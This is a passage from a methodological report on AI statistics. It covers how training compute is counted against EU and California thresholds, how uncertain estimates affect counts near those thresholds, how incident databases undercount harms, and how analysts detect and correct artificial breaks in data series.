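| Pre-training | 7.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 2.0 | Probably | Probably |
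| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | 20.0 | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 | No | Unclear |
| Failed experiments | 6.0 | No | Not mentioned |
| **Total** | **37.5** | **11.2** | **9.7** |

The EU total is 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If the generated attempts didn't count, the total would be 9.2×10²⁴ and no notification would be due. On a literal reading of the guidelines, making the developer's synthetic data publicly accessible would also remove the duty to notify, because it would cut the total to 9.7×10²⁴ without changing the model. A database that recorded only pre-training compute would show 7×10²⁴.

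California's threshold is far above this model's training compute, but a programme ten times as large would raise the same problem there. Counting synthetic data would increase its total from 9.7×10²⁵ to 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP, which would put it over the threshold.

The Commission also lets a provider use any method it believes to be accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. If the true total is 1.12×10²⁵, an honest provider could report anything from about 8.6×10²⁴ to 1.6×10²⁵. The two significant figures in a notification therefore suggest more precision than the rules require.

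Databases can avoid most of these conflicts by storing the components separately and calculating each legal total from them. When only a legal total is available, the record should name the law and the version of its guidance. Such a total still sets an upper limit on each component it includes. An EU figure of 1.1×10²⁵, for example, means that pre-training used no more than that, within the margin of error.

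### Why small errors matter near a threshold

Whether a model used 8×10²⁴ or 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP makes little difference to a growth trend, but under the EU Act only the higher figure brings extra duties. Outside estimates are seldom accurate enough to tell the two apart.

Suppose that a database gives a model's compute as 8×10²⁴ FLOP, with a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. This is Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. If the errors are log-normal, meaning that they follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value exceeds a threshold *T* is:

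P(true compute > *T*) = 1 − Φ[(log₁₀ *T* − log₁₀ estimate) / σ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. The calculation takes three steps:

1. A 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so σ = log₁₀ 3 / 1.645 = 0.477 / 1.645 = 0.290.
2. The gap between the estimate and the threshold is log₁₀(10²⁵ / 8×10²⁴) = log₁₀ 1.25 = 0.097, which is 0.33 standard deviations.
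3. About 63% of a normal distribution lies below 0.33, which leaves 37% above it.

The model therefore has about a 37% chance of being over the threshold, although a simple list would put it under. The chance would be 44% with a "Likely" grade and 46% with a "Speculative" grade. If the estimate were as accurate as the Commission asks, with a 90% interval of a factor of 1.3, the chance would be 8%.

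The 37% is probably slightly too high. Small models are more common than large ones, so overestimates are likely to outnumber underestimates among models with estimates near the threshold.

### Publishing an expected count

A database can use these probabilities to say how many models are above a threshold without deciding each case. The expected number is the sum of the individual probabilities. Here is an example with six invented models:

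| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | Above 10²⁵ on a yes-or-no list? | Probability of being above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10²⁵ | Confident | Yes | 95% |
| B | 1.2×10²⁵ | Confident | Yes | 61% |
| C | 9×10²⁴ | Speculative | No | 48% |
| D | 8×10²⁴ | Confident | No | 37% |
| E | 6×10²⁴ | Likely | No | 36% |
| F | 2×10²⁴ | Speculative | No | 22% |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **3.0** |

A yes-or-no list gives two models, while the expected count is three. The list's count is too low because it leaves out the four models just under the threshold, at least one of which probably belongs above it. If the errors are independent, there is about an 84% chance that the true number is between two and four.

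Errors shared across models, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation, leave the expected count at three but widen the range around it. Analysts can find that range by simulation.

Real counts have the same problem. The Act's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. When the Commission published them, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that exceeded this compute threshold and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Counting only the certain cases would give 201, and adding the possible ones would give 327. If the uncertain models had, on average, a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, the expected count would be 264.

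An expected count is useful for statistics but can't show whether a particular company has to notify. The company's own records are much better evidence of that than an outsider's probability estimate.

### When the largest models are missing

Probabilities help only with models that have a compute estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives training compute for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, or 63%. "Notable" models are those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, state-of-the-art or historically important. The number with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes the fall mainly to gaps in the data, partly because small models take time to gain the citations or users that make them notable, and partly because leading developers now publish fewer details.

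Newer evidence, including Islam and Zaman's check of official documents, supports the same conclusion. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, and the researchers listed training compute among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. They also changed the questions between the two editions, so part of the drop may reflect a harder test.

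Missing data distorts a trend when the missing models are the largest ones. Suppose the largest model's compute grows fivefold a year. At first every developer discloses its compute, but the leaders gradually stop. After five years, the largest model with a published figure has only a tenth of the compute of the largest model overall. Real growth over the period is 5⁵, or 3,125-fold, but the published figures show 312-fold growth, or 3.2-fold a year. Scaling therefore appears to have slowed even though its rate hasn't changed. If the leaders all stopped disclosing in the same year, the series would show a sudden drop instead.

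Rough estimates are therefore better than leaving out the leading developers. Analysts can fit the trend to well-documented models only, then again with speculative estimates included, and publish both results. It also helps to report the share of each year's models that have a compute figure, with the largest developers shown separately.

The EU's list of systemic-risk models could fill some of the gaps, because a listed model with no published compute figure probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning that only a limit on its value is known. For a given trend line, the fitting software calculates the probability of each estimated value and, for each censored observation, the probability of a value above 10²⁵ FLOP. It then chooses the line that makes all the observations together most probable.

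The list is an imperfect source of such limits. The Commission can designate a model for reasons other than compute, and it can remove one whose provider shows that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so a listed model's final training run may have used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. And the limit gives little information about the largest models, since Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50 times higher.

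Some large models may never appear in any public source. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU Act may apply to models they never release publicly. The authorities also depend heavily on what developers tell them. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs and to find undeclared ones.

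### How many models will pass the thresholds

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed various training compute thresholds up to 2030. The researchers first projected the compute of the largest training run from spending on hardware, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that level much as it had been since 2010, adjusted for how many developers would stay close to the leader. Finally, they simulated models on this basis and counted those above each threshold.

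| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest hardware cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models with known compute released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the leader's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

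The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The projections for the start of 2027 can soon be checked, but a fair check has to count the same kind of model. Epoch AI counted each new training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. A regulator that counted every released variant would get a higher number.

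The projections also leave out models that are not notable or have no compute estimate. This matters little near the frontier, where almost every publicly known model is notable, but it causes a large undercount far below it. In May 2025, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI therefore warns that the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection. As the frontier moves up, the same warning will apply to models at 10²⁵ FLOP and eventually 10²⁶ FLOP.

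Growth on this scale pressures lawmakers to raise the thresholds. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

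If the Commission raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of systemic-risk models could fall sharply even if the models did not change. A consistent series should therefore count models above fixed values such as 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and record each model's legal status, with a date, in a separate field.

### Is training compute still a useful measure?

Lawmakers chose training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do, but that link is weakening because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that training efficiency improves 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which compounds to between 6-fold and 149-fold over three years. A level of ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 might need only 1.7×10²⁴ in 2026, or even 7×10²², which is below the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

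Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between training compute and ability. Compute used to practice tasks may improve a model by a different amount than the same compute used for pre-training on more text. Two models with the same total compute can therefore have quite different abilities.

Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model run longer on each question. A company might release one model with a fast mode and a slow mode that solves much harder problems. Both modes have the same training compute, because neither the EU's total nor California's includes the compute that customers use to run the model.

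The European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy but defends it as practical. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate before training starts, when they can't yet run benchmarks on the model. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate models below it on other grounds. Developers can count compute for reinforcement learning like any other, as long as the rules specify whether to include the compute used to generate attempts.

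This defence works for a first filter that regulators use to choose which models to examine. It works less well for a time series, because a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 may be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. A chart of models above that threshold shows how many developers can afford training at that scale, but analysts who want to track capability also need benchmark results. A database can also record the compute used per answer where developers publish it, since training totals leave it out.

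## Estimating what the incident record misses

An unreported incident leaves no entry in an incident database, whereas a compute database can list a model with its compute figure blank, so users can see that something is missing. Analysts therefore have to infer how many incidents are missing. They can compare the database with a fuller record, measure how much several databases overlap, or count only events too serious to go unnoticed.

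### Six stages between an event and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to enter a public database. Its chance of being listed is the product of six rates, where each rate is the share of events reaching a stage that go on to pass it.

The table applies this to two kinds of harm, using invented rates. The credit-scoring case follows an example from Mengesha and colleagues, in which a model outside the English-speaking world penalises people from certain postcodes.

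| Stage | What has to happen | Fatal robotaxi crash | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 20% |
| Attribution | They recognise that AI contributed | 95% | 25% |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | 100% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 90% | 20% |
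| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 100% | 90% |
| **All six** | | **81%** | **0.045%** |

At these rates, the database would list about four in five fatal crashes but only about one in 2,200 unfair credit scores. In a year with ten fatal crashes and 100,000 unfair scores, it would list eight crashes and 45 scores. If a newspaper investigation then doubled the disclosure rate for unfair scores, their count would rise to 90 without any change in the harm.

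An analyst who knew the rates could estimate the total by dividing the 45 recorded cases by 0.00045, which gives 100,000. But errors in the rates also multiply, so if each of the six assumed rates were 1.5 times the true one, the estimate would be about one-eleventh of the true total.

Researchers have measured few of these rates. On disclosure, Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8% of US victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,901 AI incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found only 33 of them (1.7%) reported there. US law requires these filings to cover risks that matter to investors, so many of the omissions were probably legal. On capture, *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards,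 Benn and Zilka, 2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach AIID, and that almost all of those that do come from reports in English.

Official investigation doesn't guarantee a public record. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation-safety data, cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial air accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

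A low reporting rate distorts a trend only if the rate changes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. If 4.8% of victims complained in both years, the number of victims rose 1.5-fold, but if the share who complained rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, the number of victims stayed about the same.

Reporting rates change over time. In aviation, news attention per fatal accident grew between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. For AI, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposing effects on reporting to AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but journalists may lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of interest probably has the larger effect, which would make recent counts too low compared with earlier ones.

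### Comparing AIID with mandatory crash reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test a news-based database against a fuller record. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and the miles driven each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these collision reports with AIID's self-driving incidents, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, which actually contains 74, so the exact dates are uncertain.)

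| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match |
| Highest correlation after shifting AIID's series by up to six months | 0.199, with AIID two months behind; not statistically significant |
| Months that both series place in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance (kappa 0.062) |
| Change points, meaning dates when a series shifts to a new level or trend | California has five, and AIID shares two of them |

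The phases are six labels, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. One label, "no evidenced occurrence", applied to 54% of AIID's months but to none of California's, so the two series' labels could not match in those months. In the remaining months, they matched only about a third of the time.

In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended its operations. The company's collision reports in California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. AIID's incident count rose slightly over the next six months, though the rise was not statistically significant, and Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of media coverage. Anyone relying on AIID alone would have missed the fall in collisions.

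These results are strong evidence against using AIID's monthly counts to track self-driving crashes, but weaker evidence that AIID's selection is badly skewed, because its counts are so small. AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while California had up to 22. If California received an average of ten reports a month, with a standard deviation of five, and AIID listed a random 7% of them, the correlation between the two monthly counts would be only about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.123 is still lower, but it is fairer to compare it with 0.4 than with 1.

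The two series also cover different events. AIID's includes incidents outside California and some that were not crashes, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. AIID may also add fewer new incidents when failures repeat. Russo and colleagues explain that it classifies an event as a "variant" if its cause, harm and system resemble those of an earlier incident, so a minor collision much like a previous one might not get its own incident number.

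The comparison between Californian collisions and AIID incidents suggests that AIID undercounts other harms too. A crash leaves physical damage, and the vehicle's operator is easy to identify. Neither is true of unfair credit decisions, so AIID's count of them is probably even less reliable. But researchers can't use the ratio of collisions to incidents to correct the number of deepfakes, because deepfakes pass through the six stages at different rates.

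Abraham and colleagues also did not test whether AIID catches the worst crashes. They found its individual reports more useful than its totals. They read the reports and identified Waymo's early testing in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in California. However, they already knew the industry's history, so this was an easy test of the reports' usefulness.

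### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Most harms have no mandatory record to compare with, but they may appear in several incomplete lists. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between these lists to estimate how many events are on none of them. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

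Suppose that database A lists 200 incidents, database B lists 300, and 60 are in both. A therefore holds 60 of B's 300 incidents, or 20%. If A also holds 20% of all incidents, the total is 200 / 0.20 = 1,000. In general:

estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

Together the databases list 440 different incidents, so an estimated 560 are missing from both. Chapman's estimate, which corrects the formula for small samples, gives a total of 991 incidents, with a 95% interval of about 807 to 1,175.

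The calculation assumes that an incident in A is no more or less likely than any other incident to be in B. This assumption fails for AIID, AIAAIC and AIM because they draw on much the same news. An incident that never reaches the news has almost no chance of entering any of them, so the estimate of 1,000 covers at most the incidents that were reported somewhere. If another 4,000 went unreported, the overlap would look the same.

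The estimate can be too low even for reported incidents, because both databases are likely to pick up the famous ones. In this invented example, the lists are the same size as before, but 200 of the 1,000 reported incidents received wide coverage:

| | Wide coverage | Little coverage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| In database A | 120 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 200 |
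| In database B | 180 (90%) | 120 (15%) | 300 |
| In both | 108 | 12 | 120 |

The databases selected incidents independently within each group, but the prominent incidents doubled the overlap. The formula therefore now gives 200 × 300 / 120 = 500, half the true number.

Poor matching has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. If an analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the original example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. Pooling the databases without matching their records is therefore not enough for capture-recapture. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM without removing duplicates between them. Allmendinger and colleagues did the kind of matching the method needs, grouping records from the same three databases into 9,001 incidents.

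An experiment shows that sources can badly mislead when they lose records for the same reason. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded sessions of AI agents on a test system that kept a true count of their actions. Two sets of activity logs both lost records whenever the software that forwarded them was shut down. Another source, the final state of the system and the data sent out of it, did not rely on that software and showed many of the actions.

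The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs with all these sources, but in only 10 with the two sets of logs alone. The other 23 of the 300 planned runs were set aside for technical problems. News databases resemble the two sets of logs, since an incident that the press ignores is missing from every one of these databases.

The estimate can also be wrong without any obvious sign. In a separate simulation, Theodoro increased the loss of log records by a fifth for actions that could not be detected from the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

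A better design for estimating missed AI incidents would compare a news database with records produced in a different way, such as insurance claims, hospital records or mandatory reports. Analysts can also account for some events being more likely to be reported than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) did this for deaths at sea, and estimated that existing records held 62–81% of deaths and 53–72% of fatal incidents. Its sources may still be partly dependent on one another.

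If only news databases are available, it is best to publish the result as a rough minimum, along with the matching rules. Kumar and colleagues were more cautious and did not estimate what was missing from their registry of agent failures, because their sources overlap and are not a random sample.

### Would a severity cut-off give a complete record?

Seismologists face a similar problem, because their instruments miss many small earthquakes. They estimate the magnitude above which a catalogue holds nearly every earthquake, called the magnitude of completeness, and exclude smaller earthquakes when they measure trends.

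Seismologists can find the magnitude above which a catalogue is complete because earthquake sizes follow a regular pattern. In a typical region, each one-point drop in magnitude brings roughly ten times as many earthquakes. Suppose a catalogue has 10 earthquakes of at least magnitude 5, 100 of at least magnitude 4, and 1,000 of at least magnitude 3. It should then have about 10,000 of at least magnitude 2. If it has only 3,000, it is probably complete down to about magnitude 3 but not much lower.

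AI incidents have no equivalent pattern, so a shortage of minor incidents can't be used to tell where a database becomes incomplete. They also lack a reliable measure of size. Abraham and colleagues rated AIID's 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 on a severity scale based on national-security impact. They put 72 in the lowest two categories, three in "substantial" and none in "severe", so a cut-off at "severe" would leave no incidents to count. Even the fatal crashes involving a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 were rated below "severe".

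Counting deaths would be more objective, and serious events are recorded more often. The study of migrant deaths found that incidents were more likely to be reported when more people were killed, but the records still missed more than a quarter of fatal incidents. Reporting of large incidents may also have become more likely over the years, so a cut-off suitable for recent data could be too low for older data.

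For AI, the larger difficulty is attributing harm, even serious harm, to the system involved. A newspaper may report a suicide without anyone knowing that the person had confided in a chatbot. A person who is wrongly arrested may never learn that the police used facial recognition. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union list of only ten such US cases up to 2024, all of which had reached the courts or the press.

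A high cut-off also removes slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The paper classifies the harm by its outcome, a death. The case of a child who became just as dependent but survived would fall below a cut-off based on deaths, and might never appear in the news.

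A severity cut-off is most promising where harm is visible and AI's role is obvious, as with deaths in driverless-car crashes. Analysts can test the cut-off by calculating what share of the events in a mandatory record the database holds at each level of severity. If the database held all 8 fatal crashes, 18 of 120 crashes with injuries and 20 of 900 with only property damage, it would be 100%, 15% and 2% complete at those levels. Only the fatal crashes would be covered well enough to support a trend, and eight are too few to show much of one. Analysts need to repeat the test every year because coverage can change.

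### Dividing harm by exposure

Even with a complete count of incidents, researchers would have to divide by exposure to tell whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues first define the harm and the exposure in a single question of the form "Among these people or systems, in this situation, how many suffer or cause this harm per year?" They then grade the evidence for each part in four tiers.

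| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crashes that companies must report to the US road-safety regulator |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Miles driven by self-driving cars |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors |
| 4 | Make no estimate | AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms |

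Tier 4 applies when experts can't agree or their estimates span more than a factor of 100. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result, so a precise crash count doesn't make up for a rough guess at mileage.

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. The regulator's data contain 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

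The 2025 mileage is the least reliable figure. The researchers estimated it by scaling up Waymo's own figures, using the average of the company's shares of industry miles (49%) and crash reports (68%). A company's share of crashes is a poor measure of its share of miles. But using either percentage alone would still put the 2025 rate below the 2024 rate, at between roughly 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles.

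The harms and the exposure must also cover the same events. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles. All the miles were driven in California, but the incidents come from several places, so the rate is too high for California by an unknown amount, even before allowing for incidents that AIID missed.

A weak proxy for exposure can determine the estimated risk. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure to deepfakes by how many users of GitHub, a software-sharing site, had bookmarked eight deepfake tools, giving less weight to older bookmarks. Deepfake incidents in AIID averaged 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, the highest level in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because bookmarks had also increased. Bookmarks reflect interest among programmers and miss people who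 use commercial apps, so this is weak evidence that deepfakes became less harmful per use.

Deliberate harms are especially hard to measure this way. The exposure for a scam is the number of attempts, but criminals don't report the attempts that fail. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classify the trend in harm per attempt as unknown for both deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled attacks on financial firms.

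### How the chatbot estimates work

Their main example is the case of chatbots and self-harm, in which harmful conversations grew more slowly than use. No source gives either number, so they built both from Tier 2 evidence in four steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. About 18% of them were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%, extends the figure to all chatbots. This gives 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
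3. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every week gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, the researchers inferred that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

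Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 / 3). The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its conclusion that the rate fell is correct.

Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They assume that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. This gives a weight of 58.6% to falling harm per conversation, 9.8% to rising harm and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". By the paper's formulas, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulated cases, but the method moves some of that weight to "unclassifiable" because harm does not fall in the other cases.

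The simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same factor, and the error would cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from the percentages in the fourth step, so it adds little to OpenAI's finding that its newer models respond better.

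There are good reasons to doubt that those percentages apply so widely. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, where bad responses are probably more common than usual. It published no figures for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and users can choose a model other than the default. Models also tend to respond worse as a conversation gets longer. Finally, an undesirable response doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

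Applying OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots is also riskier for 2025 than for 2024, because ChatGPT's share of use had fallen. Character.AI alone grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million. If other services handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly 60% of the time, the overall rate would be about 42% instead of 33%, which is still lower than in 2024. The fall would be in doubt only if the other services had been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and had since become worse, and nobody has measured whether that happened.

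Few of these conversations become public, so more news reports wouldn't settle this. For harms this private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and chatbot companies' data. The most useful data would come from testing every major chatbot on the same set of conversations each year, and from each company's count of how often such conversations occur.

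## Finding and correcting artificial breaks in a series

If a database starts recording a larger or smaller share of incidents, its count rises or falls even if the true number stays the same. Analysts have to find these artificial breaks and estimate their size before they can measure a trend across them.

### What causes a break

| Change | Typical effect on the series |
|---|---|
| The database adds news sources | The count rises, mostly for the countries and languages that the new sources cover |
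| Editors change the inclusion rules | Whole types of event appear or disappear |
| A new classifier replaces an old one | Some types of incident rise and others fall |
| The press takes a sudden interest in one kind of harm | The count for that harm rises, and may stay high if journalists keep looking for it |
| A company searches its old logs after a scandal | Many old incidents enter the database at once |

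Log searches can distort a series in two ways. Suppose a company searches its logs for 2025 and 2026 and discloses 30 incidents that nobody knew about. If editors date them by disclosure, the count spikes in the month of the disclosure. If editors date them by occurrence, 2025 and 2026 look worse than 2024 only because nobody searched the 2024 logs.

New categories cause breaks too. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI technologies that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Updating the categories fixes this, but each update makes older records harder to compare with newer ones.

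### AIM's new method of November 2024

AIM switched to language models in November 2024. Since then, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, has discarded events that seem unrelated, and a larger one, GPT-4o, has checked the rest. Any AIM chart that includes data from before and after the switch may therefore compare the output of two methods.

The OECD's re-annotation of the older entries, meant to make the series consistent, appears to be unfinished. On 2 December 2026, more than two years after the change, the OECD's methodology page still described the re-annotation as under way, with no completion date or list of the years already done. Until it is finished, the early part of the series may mix old and new labels.

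Even when complete, the re-annotation may not remove the break. The OECD describes it as covering "historical incidents and hazards", which suggests that the new models are checking only the events that the old classifiers accepted. Suppose the old method accepted 100 events in a typical month. The new method would reject 20 of those and accept another 60 that the old one had rejected, for a total of 140. Before re-annotation, the switch in methods creates a 1.4-fold jump, from 100 to 140. After re-annotation, the old month shows only 80 events, and the jump grows to 1.75-fold. To avoid this, the OECD would have to run the new models on all AI-related events from the earlier years, including the rejected ones.

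AIM may also have changed since November 2024. The methodology page gives its output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. AIM grew by about 33 entries a day in autumn 2026, so the lower figure may be out of date. In that case, output has roughly tripled under one published description of the method, and an outsider can't tell how much of the increase came from changes in the news and how much from adjustments to the software.

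### A change of meaning in Epoch AI's database

A break can change what a field means without changing the numbers. In June 2024, for example, Epoch AI switched to 90% intervals for its confidence grades. A chart of training compute would look the same before and after, but an analyst who gives more weight to "Confident" records is now assuming that each is accurate to within a factor of three, a test that graders were not applying in 2023. Epoch AI's *Changelog* doesn't mention any re-grading of older records. Analysts can regrade a sample of them under the current definition and count how many grades change.

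Other changes listed in the changelog may also have created breaks. In May 2025 Epoch AI revised its formula for the power used in training, to allow for models that predate modern data centres. Estimates for the same old model may therefore differ between copies downloaded before and after that date. In July 2025 it extended its documentation from notable models to every model it records. Anyone who then switched from the notable models to the full list would see a jump in the number of models that did not reflect an increase in releases.

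### How climate scientists correct station records

Climate scientists have to correct for thousands of changes like these, because weather stations move, replace their instruments and end up surrounded by buildings. The most common correction method compares stations in pairs, according to Chan et al. (2024). Menne and Williams (2009), in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*, set out an automatic version with six steps:

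1. For each station, the software looks at the 100 nearest stations and selects those whose month-to-month changes are most similar. It aims to have at least seven of these neighbours at all times.
2. It subtracts each neighbour's temperatures from the station's own. Most of the weather affects both places and cancels out, so an artificial step is easier to see.
3. It searches each series of differences for steps, then checks whether each one looks more like a gradual drift.
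4. It works out which station caused each step. If station A shows a step against many neighbours on the same date, the fault is probably at A.
5. It compares the date with the station's history. If the records show a move or a new instrument at about that time, the software uses the documented date.
6. It estimates the size of the step from at least three neighbours that had no breaks of their own for 24 months on either side. It uses the median estimate, and adjusts the record only if the estimates agree well enough to rule out zero.

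The town whose thermometer moved to the airport in 1990 can serve as a small example, with invented yearly averages in degrees Celsius:

| Year | Town | Neighbour B | Neighbour C | Town − B | Town − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| 1988 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 1989 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| 1990 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
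| 1991 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1992 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The town's temperatures vary so much from year to year that the step is hard to measure directly, but it is obvious in the differences between stations. In 1990 the town drops by about 1.0 degree relative to neighbours B and C, which stay level with each other, so the break is in the town's record. A real correction would need a third neighbour, but here the station history confirms the move.

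By convention, climate scientists adjust the older readings and leave the latest ones unchanged. Lowering the 1987–1989 values by one degree brings their average from 12.3 to 11.3, compared with 11.6 for 1990–1992. The corrected record shows the town warming by 0.3 degrees instead of cooling by 0.7.

An older approach compares each station with an average of its neighbours. When the neighbours have breaks of their own, the software wrongly attributes them to the station being tested. Menne and Williams simulated stations that had no breaks but whose neighbours each had two. The pairwise method correctly found no breaks at 95% of these stations, while the older approach did so at none.

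In real data nobody knows where all the breaks are, so Menne and Williams also tested their method on artificial records. They generated 1,000 groups of 21 stations, each with 100 years of monthly temperatures, and inserted up to ten steps per station at random. The method found 67% of the steps and mostly missed small ones. About 7% of the steps it reported were false. The corrections still removed more than 80% of the typical error in the long-term trend. When the researchers also added gradual drifts to many of the stations, 20% of the reported steps were false.

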